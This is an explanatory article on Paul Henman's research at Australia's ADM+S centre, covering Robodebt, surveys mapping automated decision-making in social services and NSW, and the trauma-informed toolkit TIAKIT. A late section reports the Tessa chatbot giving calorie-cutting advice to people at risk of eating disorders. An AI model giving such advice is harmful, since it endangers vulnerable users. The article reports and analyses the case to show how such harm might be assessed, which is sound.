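# Paul Henman's Work at the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society

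## Henman's position at the Centre and the problem it studies

Paul Henman is a professor of digital sociology and social policy at the University of Queensland, in Brisbane, and a chief investigator of the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S). The Centre is an Australian national research centre that studies what happens when organisations hand decisions, or parts of decisions, to computers. The Australian Research Council (ARC) is a federal body that funds university research, and a chief investigator is a senior researcher named on an ARC grant as sharing responsibility for the work. Henman leads the Centre's research on social services, which covers welfare payments, employment services, disability, housing, and child and family services. He has written most of this work with colleagues, and other people led some of the larger pieces.

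### The Centre and Henman's part in it

Dan Tehan, then Australia's education minister, announced ADM+S in October 2019, and it started in 2020 with RMIT University in Melbourne as its host. According to UNSW Sydney, where two of the first chief investigators worked, the federal government committed A$31.8 million over seven years. Universities and outside partners, including Google Australia, the Australian Red Cross and Volvo, promised another A$39.3 million in cash and in-kind support.

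Sources give different end dates for the Centre's funding. UNSW's *Automated decision making and society* gives 2027, the University of Queensland's grant record, *ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society*, gives 2028, and a page from QUT, another partner university, gives 2026. Seven years of funding from partway through 2020 would end in 2027, and the Centre's current projects are dated 2024 to 2027, so the 2028 date may reflect an extension.

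ADM+S divides its work by focus area and by research program. The four focus areas are news and media, mobilities (transport, broadly), health, and social services. The Centre chose them because decision-making technology was already common there and because governments and communities had long pooled resources in these areas to manage large social risks. The four research programs, Data, Machines, Institutions and People, span these areas. A researcher studying an automated welfare debt might therefore ask where the income figures came from, what the software did with them, which law allowed it, and what happened to the person who got the letter.

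Henman now leads the Centre's social services area, according to his University of Queensland staff profile, *Professor Paul Henman*. In 2019, Leanne Dowse, a professor of disability studies at UNSW, was due to co-lead the area. Henman also leads the Centre's Queensland node, which is its group of researchers at the university.

Henman trained in computer science and sociology, and in 1996 he completed a doctorate on computers in the federal Department of Social Security, which then ran Australia's welfare payments. He also spent some time in the public service, where, according to ADM+S's *Paul Henman*, he asked too many "career-limiting questions". His early articles on the department were written well before governments worried much about AI. In *Computer Technology* (1997) he objected to the habit of treating computers as neutral tools of policy. He argued that the department's machines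 made parts of people's lives knowable to officials, and so governable. Henman (1999), in *The bane and benefits of computers in Australia's Department of Social Security*, followed two new policies through the department, by then his employer, and found computers being used to administer, automate, protect, monitor and evaluate policy, and to model future policy.

### Why the Centre studies automation and not only AI

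Automated decision-making (ADM) means using computer systems to make, guide or feed into decisions, whether or not the systems count as AI. An Australian Senate committee used a similarly broad definition in the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*. Under that definition, a computer may make a final or interim decision, recommend a decision to an official, guide the official through the relevant facts and law, or automate some of the fact-finding. An official who personally signs every letter may still be part of an ADM process if software picked the files.

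Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and colleagues (2024) explained why the Centre draws the boundary there in *Joint Parliamentary Committee of Public Accounts and Audit Inquiry into Public Sector AI Use*, their submission to a federal inquiry. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, led the submission. Henman is one of its nine authors, who note that not all of them agree with every comment in it.

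Their first reason is that no clear line separates AI from other automation. The New South Wales government defines AI as the ability of a computer to do what would normally require human intelligence, such as reasoning and making decisions. Read literally, that would cover much ordinary benefits software, because clerks once had to use some reasoning to work out entitlements. Meanwhile, Services Australia, which pays benefits, has used speech recognition for more than five years to identify callers and route their calls, and people tend not to think of that as AI.

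The second reason is that automation can affect a person's rights in much the same way with or without AI. Weatherall and colleagues argue for governing "the government practice, not the particular technology".

They illustrate this with jobseeker profiling. The Australian government pays outside organisations to help unemployed people into work, and has long based the level of funding on each jobseeker's estimated risk of long-term unemployment. The original tool for estimating that risk, the Job Seeker Classification Instrument, was developed using multiple regression, a standard statistical method for estimating how much each characteristic, such as age or schooling, raises or lowers an outcome when the others are held constant. Programmers then coded the results into the tool. Weatherall and colleagues understand, but do not present as confirmed, that its replacement, the Job Seeker Assessment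 Framework, uses machine learning, in which software identifies the combinations of characteristics associated with long-term unemployment in past cases.

Many people would call the newer tool AI and the older one statistics. To the jobseeker, and probably to many people working in the system, both are black boxes that turn personal details into a risk score that has financial consequences. A law that covered only AI would have applied to this practice only after the government switched to the newer tool.

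Because the wide definition covers both routing a call and cancelling a benefit, it gives a regulator little help in deciding where to look first. Machine learning also brings its own difficulties, and here Henman has drawn a distinction that the Centre uses.

### Coded rules and machinic judgement

In a 2020 book chapter, "Governing by algorithms and algorithmic governmentality", Henman wrote about a move "towards machinic judgement". Weatherall and colleagues draw on the chapter when they call machine learning systems "judgement machines" and contrast them with systems that apply coded rules.

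A rule-based system is software that applies law or policy as "if X, then Y" rules. For example, if fortnightly income is above a threshold, the system reduces the payment by a specified amount. The same facts always produce the same answer, and a lawyer can check that answer against the statute.

A pattern-based system finds regularities in past cases and uses them to estimate how likely something is in a new one, for example that a person will still be out of work in a year or that a claim contains an error. No statute sets the right answer. An analyst can test such estimates over thousands of people, but it is much harder for one person to contest her own, because if the software gives her a 70 per cent risk of long unemployment and she finds work in a month, that alone does not make the estimate wrong.

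The distinction is not the same as the one between AI and non-AI systems. The old regression tool for jobseekers ran as fixed code, but it produced an estimate of risk.

Weatherall and colleagues infer that pattern-based systems are a poor fit for decisions that consist of applying clear law to facts. They suit more ambiguous work, such as deciding which cases an official should look at first. Agencies mostly use them for this kind of work, "upstream" of the formal decision. The software sorts, scores or selects cases, and then an official decides. As far as Weatherall and colleagues can tell, such systems rarely act alone where a decision has legal effects.

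That is only partly reassuring, because neither the official nor the person affected can readily see the assumptions behind a score, and an official may simply defer to it. The arrangement can also change without politicians or the public noticing. In the authors' hypothetical example, people check the output of cameras that detect drivers using phones. As the cameras become more accurate, an agency could drop the human check without buying a new system.

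It can also be hard to decide who is responsible when AI makes an error. In *Improving public services using artificial intelligence*, another 2020 work, quoted in a University of Queensland biography, Henman wrote that the legal and administrative mechanisms that keep human decisions accountable and open to appeal do not always transfer easily to AI. The blame might lie with the machine, its creators, the coders or the managers who chose to deploy it. If a government bought the software off the shelf, an outside company might also be responsible.

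### Robodebt

Robodebt, the public's name for an Australian federal scheme to recover welfare overpayments, is an important background case for this work. Its central calculation was a division followed by a comparison, and it used no AI.

The law sets the relevant benefits by what a person actually earns or receives in each fortnight, and recipients report that income to Centrelink, the government's payments service. Between about July 2015 and November 2019, the Department of Human Services checked these reports against separate income figures held by the tax office. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia's summary of the first settlement of a class action over the scheme, describes how the software took a person's income from tax office data, spread it evenly over the fortnights under review, and compared this assumed income with what the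 person had reported at the time. If the assumed income was higher, the department identified a possible overpayment.

The department then asked the person to explain the discrepancy. If they did not supply enough information, the department considered them to owe a debt. It collected these debts by cutting later benefits, taking tax refunds and recovering money from bank accounts, and it also used private debt collectors.

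In a hypothetical example of the fault, a woman earns A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the year and then loses her job. For the last 13 fortnights, she draws benefits and truthfully reports zero income.

| | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| What she earns each fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Does she draw benefits? | No | Yes |
| What averaging assumes she earns | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

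She has received what the law allows. But A$26,000 over 26 fortnights averages A$1,000, so she appears not to have reported A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$13,000 in all. The department recalculates her benefits as if she had earned that money and treats the difference between what she received and the lower amount as her debt. Averaging understates her earnings in the first half of the year by just as much, but this doesn't reduce the debt because she drew no benefits then. She can disprove the debt with payslips or bank statements if she still has them.

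Averaging is reliable only for people with steady pay. The court observed that many people on benefits have casual, part-time or intermittent work, and that ministers and senior officials should have known this made averaging unreliable. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University who analysed the government's data for the later inquiry, had warned about averaging in 2017. He recalled in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* thinking at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

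Under Robodebt, the Australian government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. Justice Beach (2026) repeated these figures in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* when he approved a second settlement. By then the government had admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on income averaging alone. Beach also referred to many documented cases of people whose deaths were connected to a Robodebt.

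The evidence about how much officials knew changed over time. In 2021 the court saw little evidence that ministers or senior public servants actually knew the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to explain it as a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy. In August 2022 the government set up a Royal Commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. The commission made thousands of documents public.

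Holmes found that lawyers inside the Department of Social Services had expressed concern in late 2014 that averaging might not fit the legislation. In February 2015 the responsible ministers received a document recording the department's advice that the law would need to change. The proposal that then went to Cabinet left out averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary. The class action used these documents to add a claim that certain officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. No court has ruled on that claim because the parties settled. Under the terms Beach approved in June 2026, the government will pay up to A$475 million in compensation, on top of the refunds and the A$112 million from 2021. In Henman's account of the causes, technology is not the main one.

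Holmes did partly blame automation. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes her as calling the removal of "the human element" at the outset a key factor in the harm. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) makes two recommendations about automation. The first is that the federal government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. People would have a clear way to seek review of automated decisions, and departments would explain on their websites, in plain language, that they use ADM and how it works. Departments would also open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. The second recommendation is for a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions for their technical workings, fairness, bias and ease of use. Like the Centre, Holmes wrote about automation in general, and rules limited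 to AI would not have covered Robodebt.

The government accepted all her recommendations at least in principle. In the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), it committed to a "comprehensive and consistent legal framework" for ADM. Progress since then has been slow. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) records a public consultation between November 2024 and January 2025. In July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the task of developing the framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, lost patience and introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. According to a report reproduced in Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), the government is unlikely to support her bill because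 it is still consulting on its own version.

Automated welfare enforcement has continued. Brookes (2026) reported on 20 October, in *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot*, that some of the most severe automated penalties for people on benefits would resume the following week. The government had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of an error-riddled IT system and failures to implement social security policy correctly.

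## Surveys of the automated systems governments use

Australian government agencies do not reliably announce that they use software to sort cases or check clients' details, so researchers have to find these automated systems before they can study them. Henman and his colleagues have conducted two surveys to identify them. The first looked for systems in social services across the country, and the second covered state and local government in New South Wales (NSW), Australia's most populous state.

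### Social services, 2020 to 2022

On 24 November 2020 the Centre held a workshop on automation in child and family services to find out what agencies were using and what it meant for workers and clients. Dela Cruz (2022) lists the speakers in *Working Paper*. Philip Gillingham of the University of Queensland gave an overview of Australia and other countries, and Joanna Redden of the University of Western Ontario spoke about the politics of data in child welfare. Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology talked about developing the technology, and Carol Ronken of the advocacy organisation Bravehearts gave observations from the field. Henman wrote up the proceedings with Brooke Ann Coco, a doctoral student at RMIT, and Lyndal Sleep, a Centre researcher now at Central Queensland University.

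Henman was also lead investigator on a larger project to map ADM in social services in Australia and the Asia-Pacific. Most knowledge of the subject came from Europe and North America. According to ADM+S's *Mapping ADM Machines in Australia and Asia-Pacific*, the team used web-scraping software to gather material from government websites, official reports and the general and specialist IT press. They built a history of each system from this material and interviewed developers and users to add detail.

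The main result was *Mapping ADM in Australian social services* (Sleep, Coco and Henman, 2022), a report describing 29 systems. To describe them consistently, Sleep, Coco and Henman adapted a framework for AI systems that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had drawn up in 2020. Their version treats an automated decision-making (ADM) system as social, cultural and political as well as technical. Describing only the software would be incomplete because the same matching program can lead to a payment or a debt notice, depending on the policy around it.

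Sleep and colleagues found extensive use of ADM in social services. The systems varied greatly in how sophisticated they were, what they did, why agencies used them and where they came from. The team's count of 29 case studies is harder to interpret, because nobody knows how many systems there were to find. Public sources also over-represent systems that ministers have announced or journalists have reported on. The team called for further mapping, in social services and in government generally.

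### The New South Wales survey

The Centre credits the project with encouraging public bodies such as the NSW Ombudsman to map ADM. The Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government, was also responding to a case at Revenue NSW, the state's debt collector, which had automated its garnishee orders. These orders take money owed to the government directly from a person's bank account. Revenue NSW issued 6,905 orders in 2010–11 and more than 1.6 million in 2018–19, and some people on low incomes suffered hardship as a result. The Ombudsman received legal advice that the system had been unlawful between early 2016 and March 2019, because no authorised person had done the reasoning that each order required. After reporting on this in 2021, the Ombudsman commissioned and paid for a statewide survey.

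*Automated Decision-Making in NSW* (Weatherall, Henman and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Weatherall is first author and shared overall responsibility with José-Miguel Bello y Villarino, a research fellow at the University of Sydney. Henman was co-chief investigator and led the design, analysis and reporting of the surveys and interviews. Under the plan in ADM+S's *Mapping automated decision-making tools in administrative decision-making in NSW*, Henman and Sleep were to lead a first stage of questionnaires and interviews. In the end, Bello y Villarino led a search of public documents and prepared the case studies with Sleep.

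In 2023 the team asked officials to list and describe their systems, searched what agencies had published, and interviewed public servants about a few systems in depth. They included a system if it helped to make a decision affecting people in the state and an agency was using it, had dropped it within the past three years, or planned to introduce it within the next three. They excluded medical decisions and purely internal business. Officials decided for themselves what counted as a single system.

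The survey of officials produced these figures:

| | State departments and agencies | Local councils |
|---|---|---|
| Asked | 206 | 128 |
| Answered | 77 | 35 |
| Reported at least one system | 46 | 14 |
| Systems reported | 136 | 77 |
| In use | 89 | 53 |
| Planned, in development or on trial | 45 | 23 |
| Most common technology | Structured decision-making tools | Fully automated, rule-based systems |
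| Most common purpose | Compliance | Serving and dealing with the public |

Compliance here includes software that lets people apply for or renew a licence. Councils often used their systems for small, repetitive jobs such as issuing parking permits. The five metropolitan councils that reported systems had 46 between them, while no rural council reported any.

Officials reported the type of technology for 99 of the 136 state systems and could choose more than one. The most common type, with 45 systems, was the structured decision-making tool, which collects and presents information and guides an official through a decision without making it. A little under a quarter were fully automated and rule-based. Eighteen assessed risk or sorted people or things into classes. Only about 8 per cent processed ordinary language, despite the excitement over ChatGPT, which had come out a few months before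 the survey. Agencies planned to add more such systems.

Weatherall and colleagues conclude from this that humans mostly remain "in the loop" and that simple automation is much more common than AI. Both conclusions fit the answers, but officials chose the labels they answered with, and they did not always use terms the way the researchers did. Many objected to the term "ADM system" and preferred "workflow system" or "online registration system". The Ministry of Health regarded traditional ADM as software that replaces human judgement, whereas its own tools typically support a person through a decision.

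The labels for a system's purpose also varied. Corrective Services officials put their partly automated decision tree for classifying prison inmates under "enforcement", while the researchers had put an inmate classification system they found in public documents under "adjudication". The researchers warn against assuming that every system under a heading such as "enforcement" carries a fixed level of risk.

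They also concluded that ADM use was increasing, based mainly on the fact that about a third of the reported systems were not yet in full use. This is weaker evidence than a second survey a few years later would be, because some planned systems will replace old ones, officials may think first of new systems, and agencies later told the Ombudsman they had dropped a few of their plans.

### Searching public documents

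Between May and July 2023 the team searched official websites, annual reports and procurement records for 16 terms, such as "algorithm", "machine learning" and "decision support". A researcher read the text around each hit. This produced 977 possible instances of automated decision-making, of which the team rated 530 as highly relevant (380 in state bodies and 150 in councils).

The search of public documents found many more possible systems than the survey, and most of them were different ones. Weatherall and colleagues could match only 12 to 18 per cent of the systems in the survey to anything in the documents. In the education portfolio, only one of nine reported systems clearly matched a highly relevant instance. If the only problem were that the survey had missed some systems, most of the systems it reported should also have appeared in the documents.

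Vocabulary partly explains the mismatches, since an agency that writes about its "digital" or "customer service" platform won't show up in a search for "automated decision". The documents also describe old systems, ideas and projects that never went ahead. But some mismatches probably point to gaps in the survey. The team found 26 highly relevant instances in the state's emergency services that matched nothing officials had reported.

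This affects how far readers can rely on the 2022 social services map, which drew heavily on public sources. If the same pattern holds nationally, searching those sources misses most of the systems officials would report if asked. The 2022 team may have found a larger share because they also read the IT press and interviewed people, but their 29 systems are best treated as a sample.

### Individual systems up close

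To learn how agencies built and checked their systems, the team sent a longer questionnaire about 54 of the 213 systems it knew of by then, and got answers on 26. It chose systems likely to raise legal or human questions, so the results do not represent the state as a whole.

Eleven of the 26 systems played no part in a formal administrative decision, and only one made such a decision alone. Before launch, officials had tested 20 systems for accuracy but only seven for accessibility to people with disabilities. External auditors had examined two. Lawyers had been on the design team for nine of the 22 systems for which respondents knew whether lawyers had taken part.

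The introduction to the NSW Ombudsman's *A map of automated decision-making in the NSW Public Sector* (2024), the special report to parliament that contains the research, overstates the scope of the last figure. It gives the figure as fewer than half of the systems reported to the researchers, but the figure is nine out of 22 systems. Some agencies without a lawyer on the design team may still have sought legal advice before launch.

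The case studies show more clearly what goes wrong. In one, the state's birth registry used software to register children automatically when the parents' details matched official data from hospitals and medical professionals. State law prohibits obscene or offensive names, but the designers had not foreseen that anyone would choose one. A journalist managed to register a baby as "Methamphetamine Rules", so the system broke the law even though it only made decisions in applicants' favour.

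Several councils had tried to automate parking enforcement with cameras. Efficiency was one motive, but council staff told the researchers that a main one was the safety of parking rangers, who reported injuries and assaults. Automation proved difficult because councils needed infrared cameras to tell whether someone was sitting in a stopped car, and much more intrusive photographs than they had expected in order to see a disability permit hanging from the mirror. The councils interviewed ended their trials.

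Other systems were capable of more automation than agencies used. In a later submission to the federal parliament, Weatherall and colleagues wrote that they had found "many technical systems" capable of operating autonomously. The NSW report is more cautious, and its example is the Water Market System, which handles water licences. That system could technically be automated further, but the agency was moving gradually and kept paper forms for established rural users. The evidence supports the submission's warning that agencies could quietly drop human checks, but it doesn't reliably show how many systems could run without them.

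### The Ombudsman's list of 275

The special report also includes the NSW Ombudsman's *Compendium of ADM systems* (2024), a list of systems with short descriptions. It has 275 entries, 198 from state bodies and 77 from councils, while the researchers analysed 213. The difference arose after the researchers had finished, when the Ombudsman wrote to every department, showed it what its portfolio had reported, and asked for corrections and missing systems. All the departments replied, including those that had ignored the survey. The Ombudsman did not follow up with councils in this way. During the survey itself, the Ombudsman had not pressed agencies to answer, in order to protect the independence of the research.

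According to the NSW Ombudsman, the list includes 77 systems that the researchers never heard about, but the state total rose by only 62, from 136 to 198. About 15 of the original entries must therefore have been removed or merged. Agencies withdrew a few, mostly abandoned plans, which may explain the difference.

The follow-up shows how much a voluntary survey can miss. In the climate, energy, environment and water portfolio, 20 of the 22 entries are late additions. Three of these, none of which were in the data the researchers analysed, decide who gets help with energy bills. One, called LARRY, checks with Centrelink whether a person holds a concession card, which affects whether they can have rebates such as the one for low-income households. A member of staff checks the electricity bill by hand. Another system does the same for a family rebate. The third uses the results of the first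 two to decide automatically whether the person qualifies for a separate national payment, so a mistake in LARRY could lose someone both a rebate and the national payment.

Because the definition was broad, the same portfolio's late additions also include software that recognises the calls of rare frogs and a tool that forecasts waves along the coast. The NSW Ombudsman kept entries like these for completeness but acknowledged that some would probably not count as ADM on closer analysis. A frog-call recogniser and the inmate classification system count equally towards the total of 275, so the total is a poor measure of how far automation affects people's lives.

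The list is more useful for finding systems to investigate. Its child protection entries include ChildStory, which contains a structured decision-making tool for staff who answer calls to the state's helpline or visit families, and Connect for Safety, which searches for approximate matches between records to give caseworkers information they might otherwise miss. Agencies supplied the descriptions, and the office did not verify them. Some omit important details. For example, the entry for a planned tool called TIP mentions only "automated risk identification". In their shorter executive report, Weatherall and colleagues describe what appears to be the same project as an attempt to predict whether a child's placement in out-of-home care will remain stable.

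### Accounts from service users

An agency's description of its own system is unlikely to mention harm, and neither the survey nor the list measures it. Sleep has tried to fill this gap through counter-mapping, which describes automated systems from the perspective of the people subject to them and contrasts this with official accounts. She took the approach from Redden, who had used it to study government use of big data in Canada. The Centre counts the work as part of the project Henman led, but Sleep is the sole author of the resulting articles.

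Sleep (2025), in *'This is NOT human services'*, used documents, interviews and web scraping to look for accounts that differ from the usual official description of automation as efficient, accurate and cheap. She found service users describing automated decisions as oppressive, harmful, punitive and inhuman. Because she set out to find dissenting accounts, the study can't establish how common such experiences are. It shows that the official descriptions are incomplete and suggests questions that a survey of officials would not cover. A related Centre project, "Automated informality", examines how people and systems interact.

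### Public registers

Each survey describes one point in time, and agencies change their software often. In the few months before the Ombudsman's list appeared, a digital assistant that answers questions about long service leave went from trial to public launch. A register that agencies had to keep up to date would help, but in March 2024, according to Weatherall and colleagues, no Australian jurisdiction required agencies to disclose their ADM systems.

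Amsterdam and Helsinki launched public registers of their automated systems in 2020. The Dutch government had a national register that was still voluntary, and the United Kingdom was testing a standard form for departments. The contents varied, but each included a plain description of the system's purpose. The NSW researchers thought such descriptions were the right place to start, because they had learned more from officials' own descriptions than from the tick-box categories. They also suggested requiring more detail about systems that make or enforce decisions than about those that only collect data.

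They saw limits to what a register could do. A person who loses a benefit is unlikely to consult one, so the agency would still have to tell her that software played a part in her case. Listing a biased system does not make it less biased, and a register that includes every booking form could make the few systems that matter most hard to find.

The researchers and the Ombudsman, Paul Miller, agreed that voluntary disclosure would not produce a complete register. Miller urged the state government to consider making disclosure mandatory, according to GovTech Review's *NSW Ombudsman maps agencies' use of ADM*. Changing how agencies are asked may also help. In February 2024 the Ministry of Health repeated the exercise through its usual channel for information requests, and every part of the health system it asked replied.

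Even less is known publicly about federal systems. The Digital Transformation Agency, which advises the federal government on technology, surveyed ADM in federal agencies in 2023. Weatherall and colleagues noted that it had not published the findings by October 2024. The Robodebt commission recommended website disclosures that would make more federal systems public, but the government has not yet finished the legal framework it promised. The Ombudsman's March 2024 list, which covers one state, remains the fullest public inventory from the Centre's surveys.

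## Tools designed with social service workers and welfare lawyers

Henman and his colleagues have built two tools. The Trauma-Informed AI Assessment Toolkit (TIAKIT) is a set of questions to help organisations that use automation, or plan to, assess whether their systems are likely to hurt people. Mortar is a computer program that helps welfare lawyers read the files Centrelink keeps on clients who are disputing a decision.

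### Why the toolkit starts from trauma

Social services that use trauma-informed practice assume that clients may have lived through trauma and try not to add to it. A women's refuge might, for example, avoid making a new resident tell her story to three different workers. Maitra, Sleep and colleagues (2025) say in *AI is being used in social services* that between 57 and 75 per cent of Australians go through at least one traumatic event. They add that whole groups can experience trauma and pass it down through generations, as First Nations people in Australia have since colonisation. If the figures are even roughly right, a service can't sensibly reserve this care for clients who disclose a history of abuse.

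Most AI audits start from the software. In *Introducing a trauma informed assessment tool for evaluators*, a set of slides for professional evaluators, Sleep lists these audits' usual concerns as bias, fairness, explainability (whether people can understand how the software reached its output), trustworthiness and accuracy. She calls this list "deficit based", because auditors who use it look for faults, and describes the team's own five principles as "needs and strengths based".

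The difference matters because software can pass a conventional audit and still hurt someone. Suppose an agency's software identifies an A$900 overpayment and texts a demand for the money to a woman who has left a partner who controlled her finances. Even if the figure is accurate, the software treats everyone alike, and the message gives the reason, she may experience the message as a threat. The definitions below paraphrase the University of Queensland's *Trauma Informed AI Assessment Toolkit*, a flyer for organisations, and the last column applies them to this example.

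| Principle | Meaning | Applied to the text message |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Protecting physical, emotional and psychological wellbeing | Could her former partner read it? |
| Trust and transparency | Giving clear information about how and why a system operates | Does it explain where the A$900 came from? |
| Collaboration | Involving service users in design, delivery and evaluation | Did people who have received such demands help to write it? |
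| Empowerment and choice | Giving users real control and power over decisions | Can she ask a person for more time? |
| Intersectionality | Considering how a person's several identities affect trauma and recovery | How might it read to an Aboriginal woman whose family has reason to fear government letters? |

The two lists overlap more than Sleep's labels suggest. Transparency has much in common with explainability, and intersectionality has some overlap with bias. Accuracy does not clearly fit under any of the five principles, although wrong decisions often cause the harm. According to the flyer, TIAKIT also draws on AI audit frameworks, so the team is adding to conventional audits rather than replacing them. An agency that uses risk scores would still need to test statistically how often they are wrong, and for whom.

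In *Trauma-Informed Computing*, Chen, McDonald and colleagues (2022) had already proposed a framework for applying trauma-informed practice to digital technology in general, with six similar principles. Henman's team narrowed the idea to social services and turned it into questions that an organisation could answer about its own system.

### From an audit framework to 100 questions

The project's first funding came from the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab, whose 2022–2023 round was about auditing AI. Applicants could request up to US$60,000 for work to be completed during 2023, according to McAlee's *2022-2023 Call for Proposals*. The lab's *2022–2023 CFP* names Henman, Sleep, Gillingham and Suzanna Fay, a criminologist at the University of Queensland, as the project's recipients. They proposed a framework for assessing how much an AI system's decisions might traumatise people or re-traumatise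 those already harmed.

Gillingham contributed only in the early stages. Suvradip Maitra, a practising lawyer and a senior research assistant at the Centre, joined the team and is first author of the resulting 149-page report, *Building a trauma-informed algorithmic assessment toolkit* (2024), followed by Sleep, Fay and Henman. The report describes the assessment as a "reflective, constructive exercise". This aim is looser than the one in the grant and more realistic, because people answering questions in an office can notice that nobody has considered whether a piece of software will cause trauma, even though they can't measure how much it will cause.

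The team built the toolkit from the principles of trauma-informed care, case studies of harm from AI, and design workshops with service providers. Its co-designers were professionals from several parts of the social services sector, who know what happens in client interviews and which questions a busy manager will answer. They were not the people who could lose payments or children, although one of the toolkit's questions is whether users helped design the AI system.

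The first version contained 100 prompt questions, grouped under the five principles. An organisation could use it for a short assessment of ten questions, a longer one focused on domains, or another focused on the type of technology.

The type of technology matters because systems go wrong in different ways. Maitra and colleagues' 2025 article distinguishes chatbots, recommender systems, recognition systems and risk-assessment systems. A chatbot can give dangerous advice. A recommender system, which chooses what to show each person, can discriminate, as when LinkedIn showed more job advertisements to men than to women. A homeless shelter in Canada stopped using facial recognition cameras because of the risk to privacy, and because people who are mentally unwell or intoxicated can hardly give informed consent. The Dutch authorities shut down a risk-assessment tool for childcare benefit fraud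 because it was racist. A question about consent would be useful to the shelter but would do little for a Dutch parent who did not know about the score.

### Working through the Tessa case

Before releasing the toolkit in May 2024, the team tried it on known cases. According to *Novel algorithmic assessment toolkit to guide the development of AI systems* (Nickels, 2024), these cases included Robodebt, a chatbot called Tessa, and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores reports of child mistreatment in a Pennsylvania county.

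Researchers designed Tessa, a chatbot, to help prevent eating disorders. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, promoted it while closing its long-running telephone helpline. Artificial intelligence features that were not part of the original design then led the chatbot to give weight-loss advice, Michigan Public (2023) reported. It told people to cut 1,000 calories a day and measure their fat with calipers, according to AusDoc's *Chatbot for patients with eating disorders shut down after delivering harmful advice*. Morris (2023) wrote in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* that the charity took Tessa offline less than a week after announcing that it would replace the helpline's staff.

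Some diet plans contain similar advice, so a reviewer checking Tessa's answers for factual accuracy might have approved it. But the psychologist Alexis Conason warned that it could worsen the symptoms of people with eating disorders.

The press accounts of Tessa allow rough answers to four of the toolkit's questions:

- "Are service users aware that an algorithmic system is used?" Probably yes, since the charity promoted Tessa as a chatbot. They are much less likely to have known that its capabilities had changed.
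- "Can the service user choose to interact with a human?" With the helpline closing, the answer at this charity was about to become no. Managers could have seen this problem before anyone typed a word to Tessa.
- "Can users opt out of being subject to the AI system?" Nobody had to use Tessa. Once the helpline closed, though, opting out would have meant losing the charity's main source of direct support.
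- "Is the AI system co-designed with users?" Researchers designed it. Even if users had helped them, that work would have applied to the version without the new features, so an answer from the design stage would have been out of date.

These answers would have given the charity good reasons to keep some human support and to reassess Tessa after the upgrade, but they would not have revealed the calorie advice. Somebody had to find that by writing to the chatbot as a person with an eating disorder might. Sharon Maxwell, who had struggled with one for years, tried Tessa after hearing that the helpline was closing. A question in the toolkit can prompt an organisation to run that kind of test, but a manager could also answer the question by repeating the supplier's assurances.

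The trials on past cases, which Nickels describes as successful, are a weak test because everyone already knew how Robodebt and Tessa had ended. Warning signs are easier to find in a system known to have failed than in one still being planned. The three named cases were also all controversial, so they can't show how often the questions would flag a harmless system.

### The online version, the game and the search for pilots

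The team then turned the document into an interactive website. According to *Trauma-Informed AI Assessment Toolkit* (Henman, Fay and colleagues, 2025), the website is intended for use at any stage from first idea to evaluation. The team also made a design game. The University of Queensland's 2026 records list Awais Hameed Khan, a research fellow there, as first author of both the website and the game, and Dan Tran, a software developer, as second author. Henman is the project's lead chief investigator.

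In February 2025 the team wrote that organisations were about to pilot the online version. The University of Queensland flyer invited organisations to pilot TIAKIT on a current, planned or potential service, alone or with the researchers' help, and to draw up a plan for improving it. They could choose whether their pilot contributed to research.

*Paper, pixels, and play*, the team's paper for the Design Research Society's June 2026 conference, describes how the team designed TIAKIT and adapted it into paper, digital and game formats. The team found value in putting the same principles into different forms, and found that the format influenced how people took part, what kind of conversation they had and how sensitive they became to issues around AI. This is plausible because, for instance, several people can move cards around a table, while a web form tends to leave one person typing.

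If the format changes the conversation, two groups using TIAKIT could identify different problems in the same chatbot. That does little harm if the aim is to get colleagues talking, but it would matter if a regulator or funder relied on the result as an audit.

The team's studies support the modest claim that professionals can use the toolkit and that it prompts discussion. No study appears to have measured whether services assessed with TIAKIT harm fewer people. Evaluations of other design toolkits have the same gap. *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition* (2026) reports a survey that showed 30 design professionals two videos of the toolkit and asked how clear and valuable it seemed. The survey did not compare the toolkit's effectiveness with a baseline.

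*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) provides somewhat closer evidence. It includes a case study of a simple algorithmic tool that supported caseworkers' decisions within a trauma-informed framework. The tool led to better outcomes, but the agency had to invest heavily to achieve them. This is some reason to think that trauma-informed design can help, but it is not evidence that a question set does. Given the investment required, a small charity could answer all 100 questions and be unable to afford the changes.

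An outcome study would be hard to run because few organisations are involved and serious harm may take years to appear. An easier first step would be to give teams disguised descriptions of past systems, some harmful and some not. Half the teams would use TIAKIT and half their normal process, and the researchers would compare the problems each group found and the false alarms it raised. Even a good result would not show whether managers would act on the teams' findings. Robodebt, for example, began after government lawyers had raised concerns about its central method.

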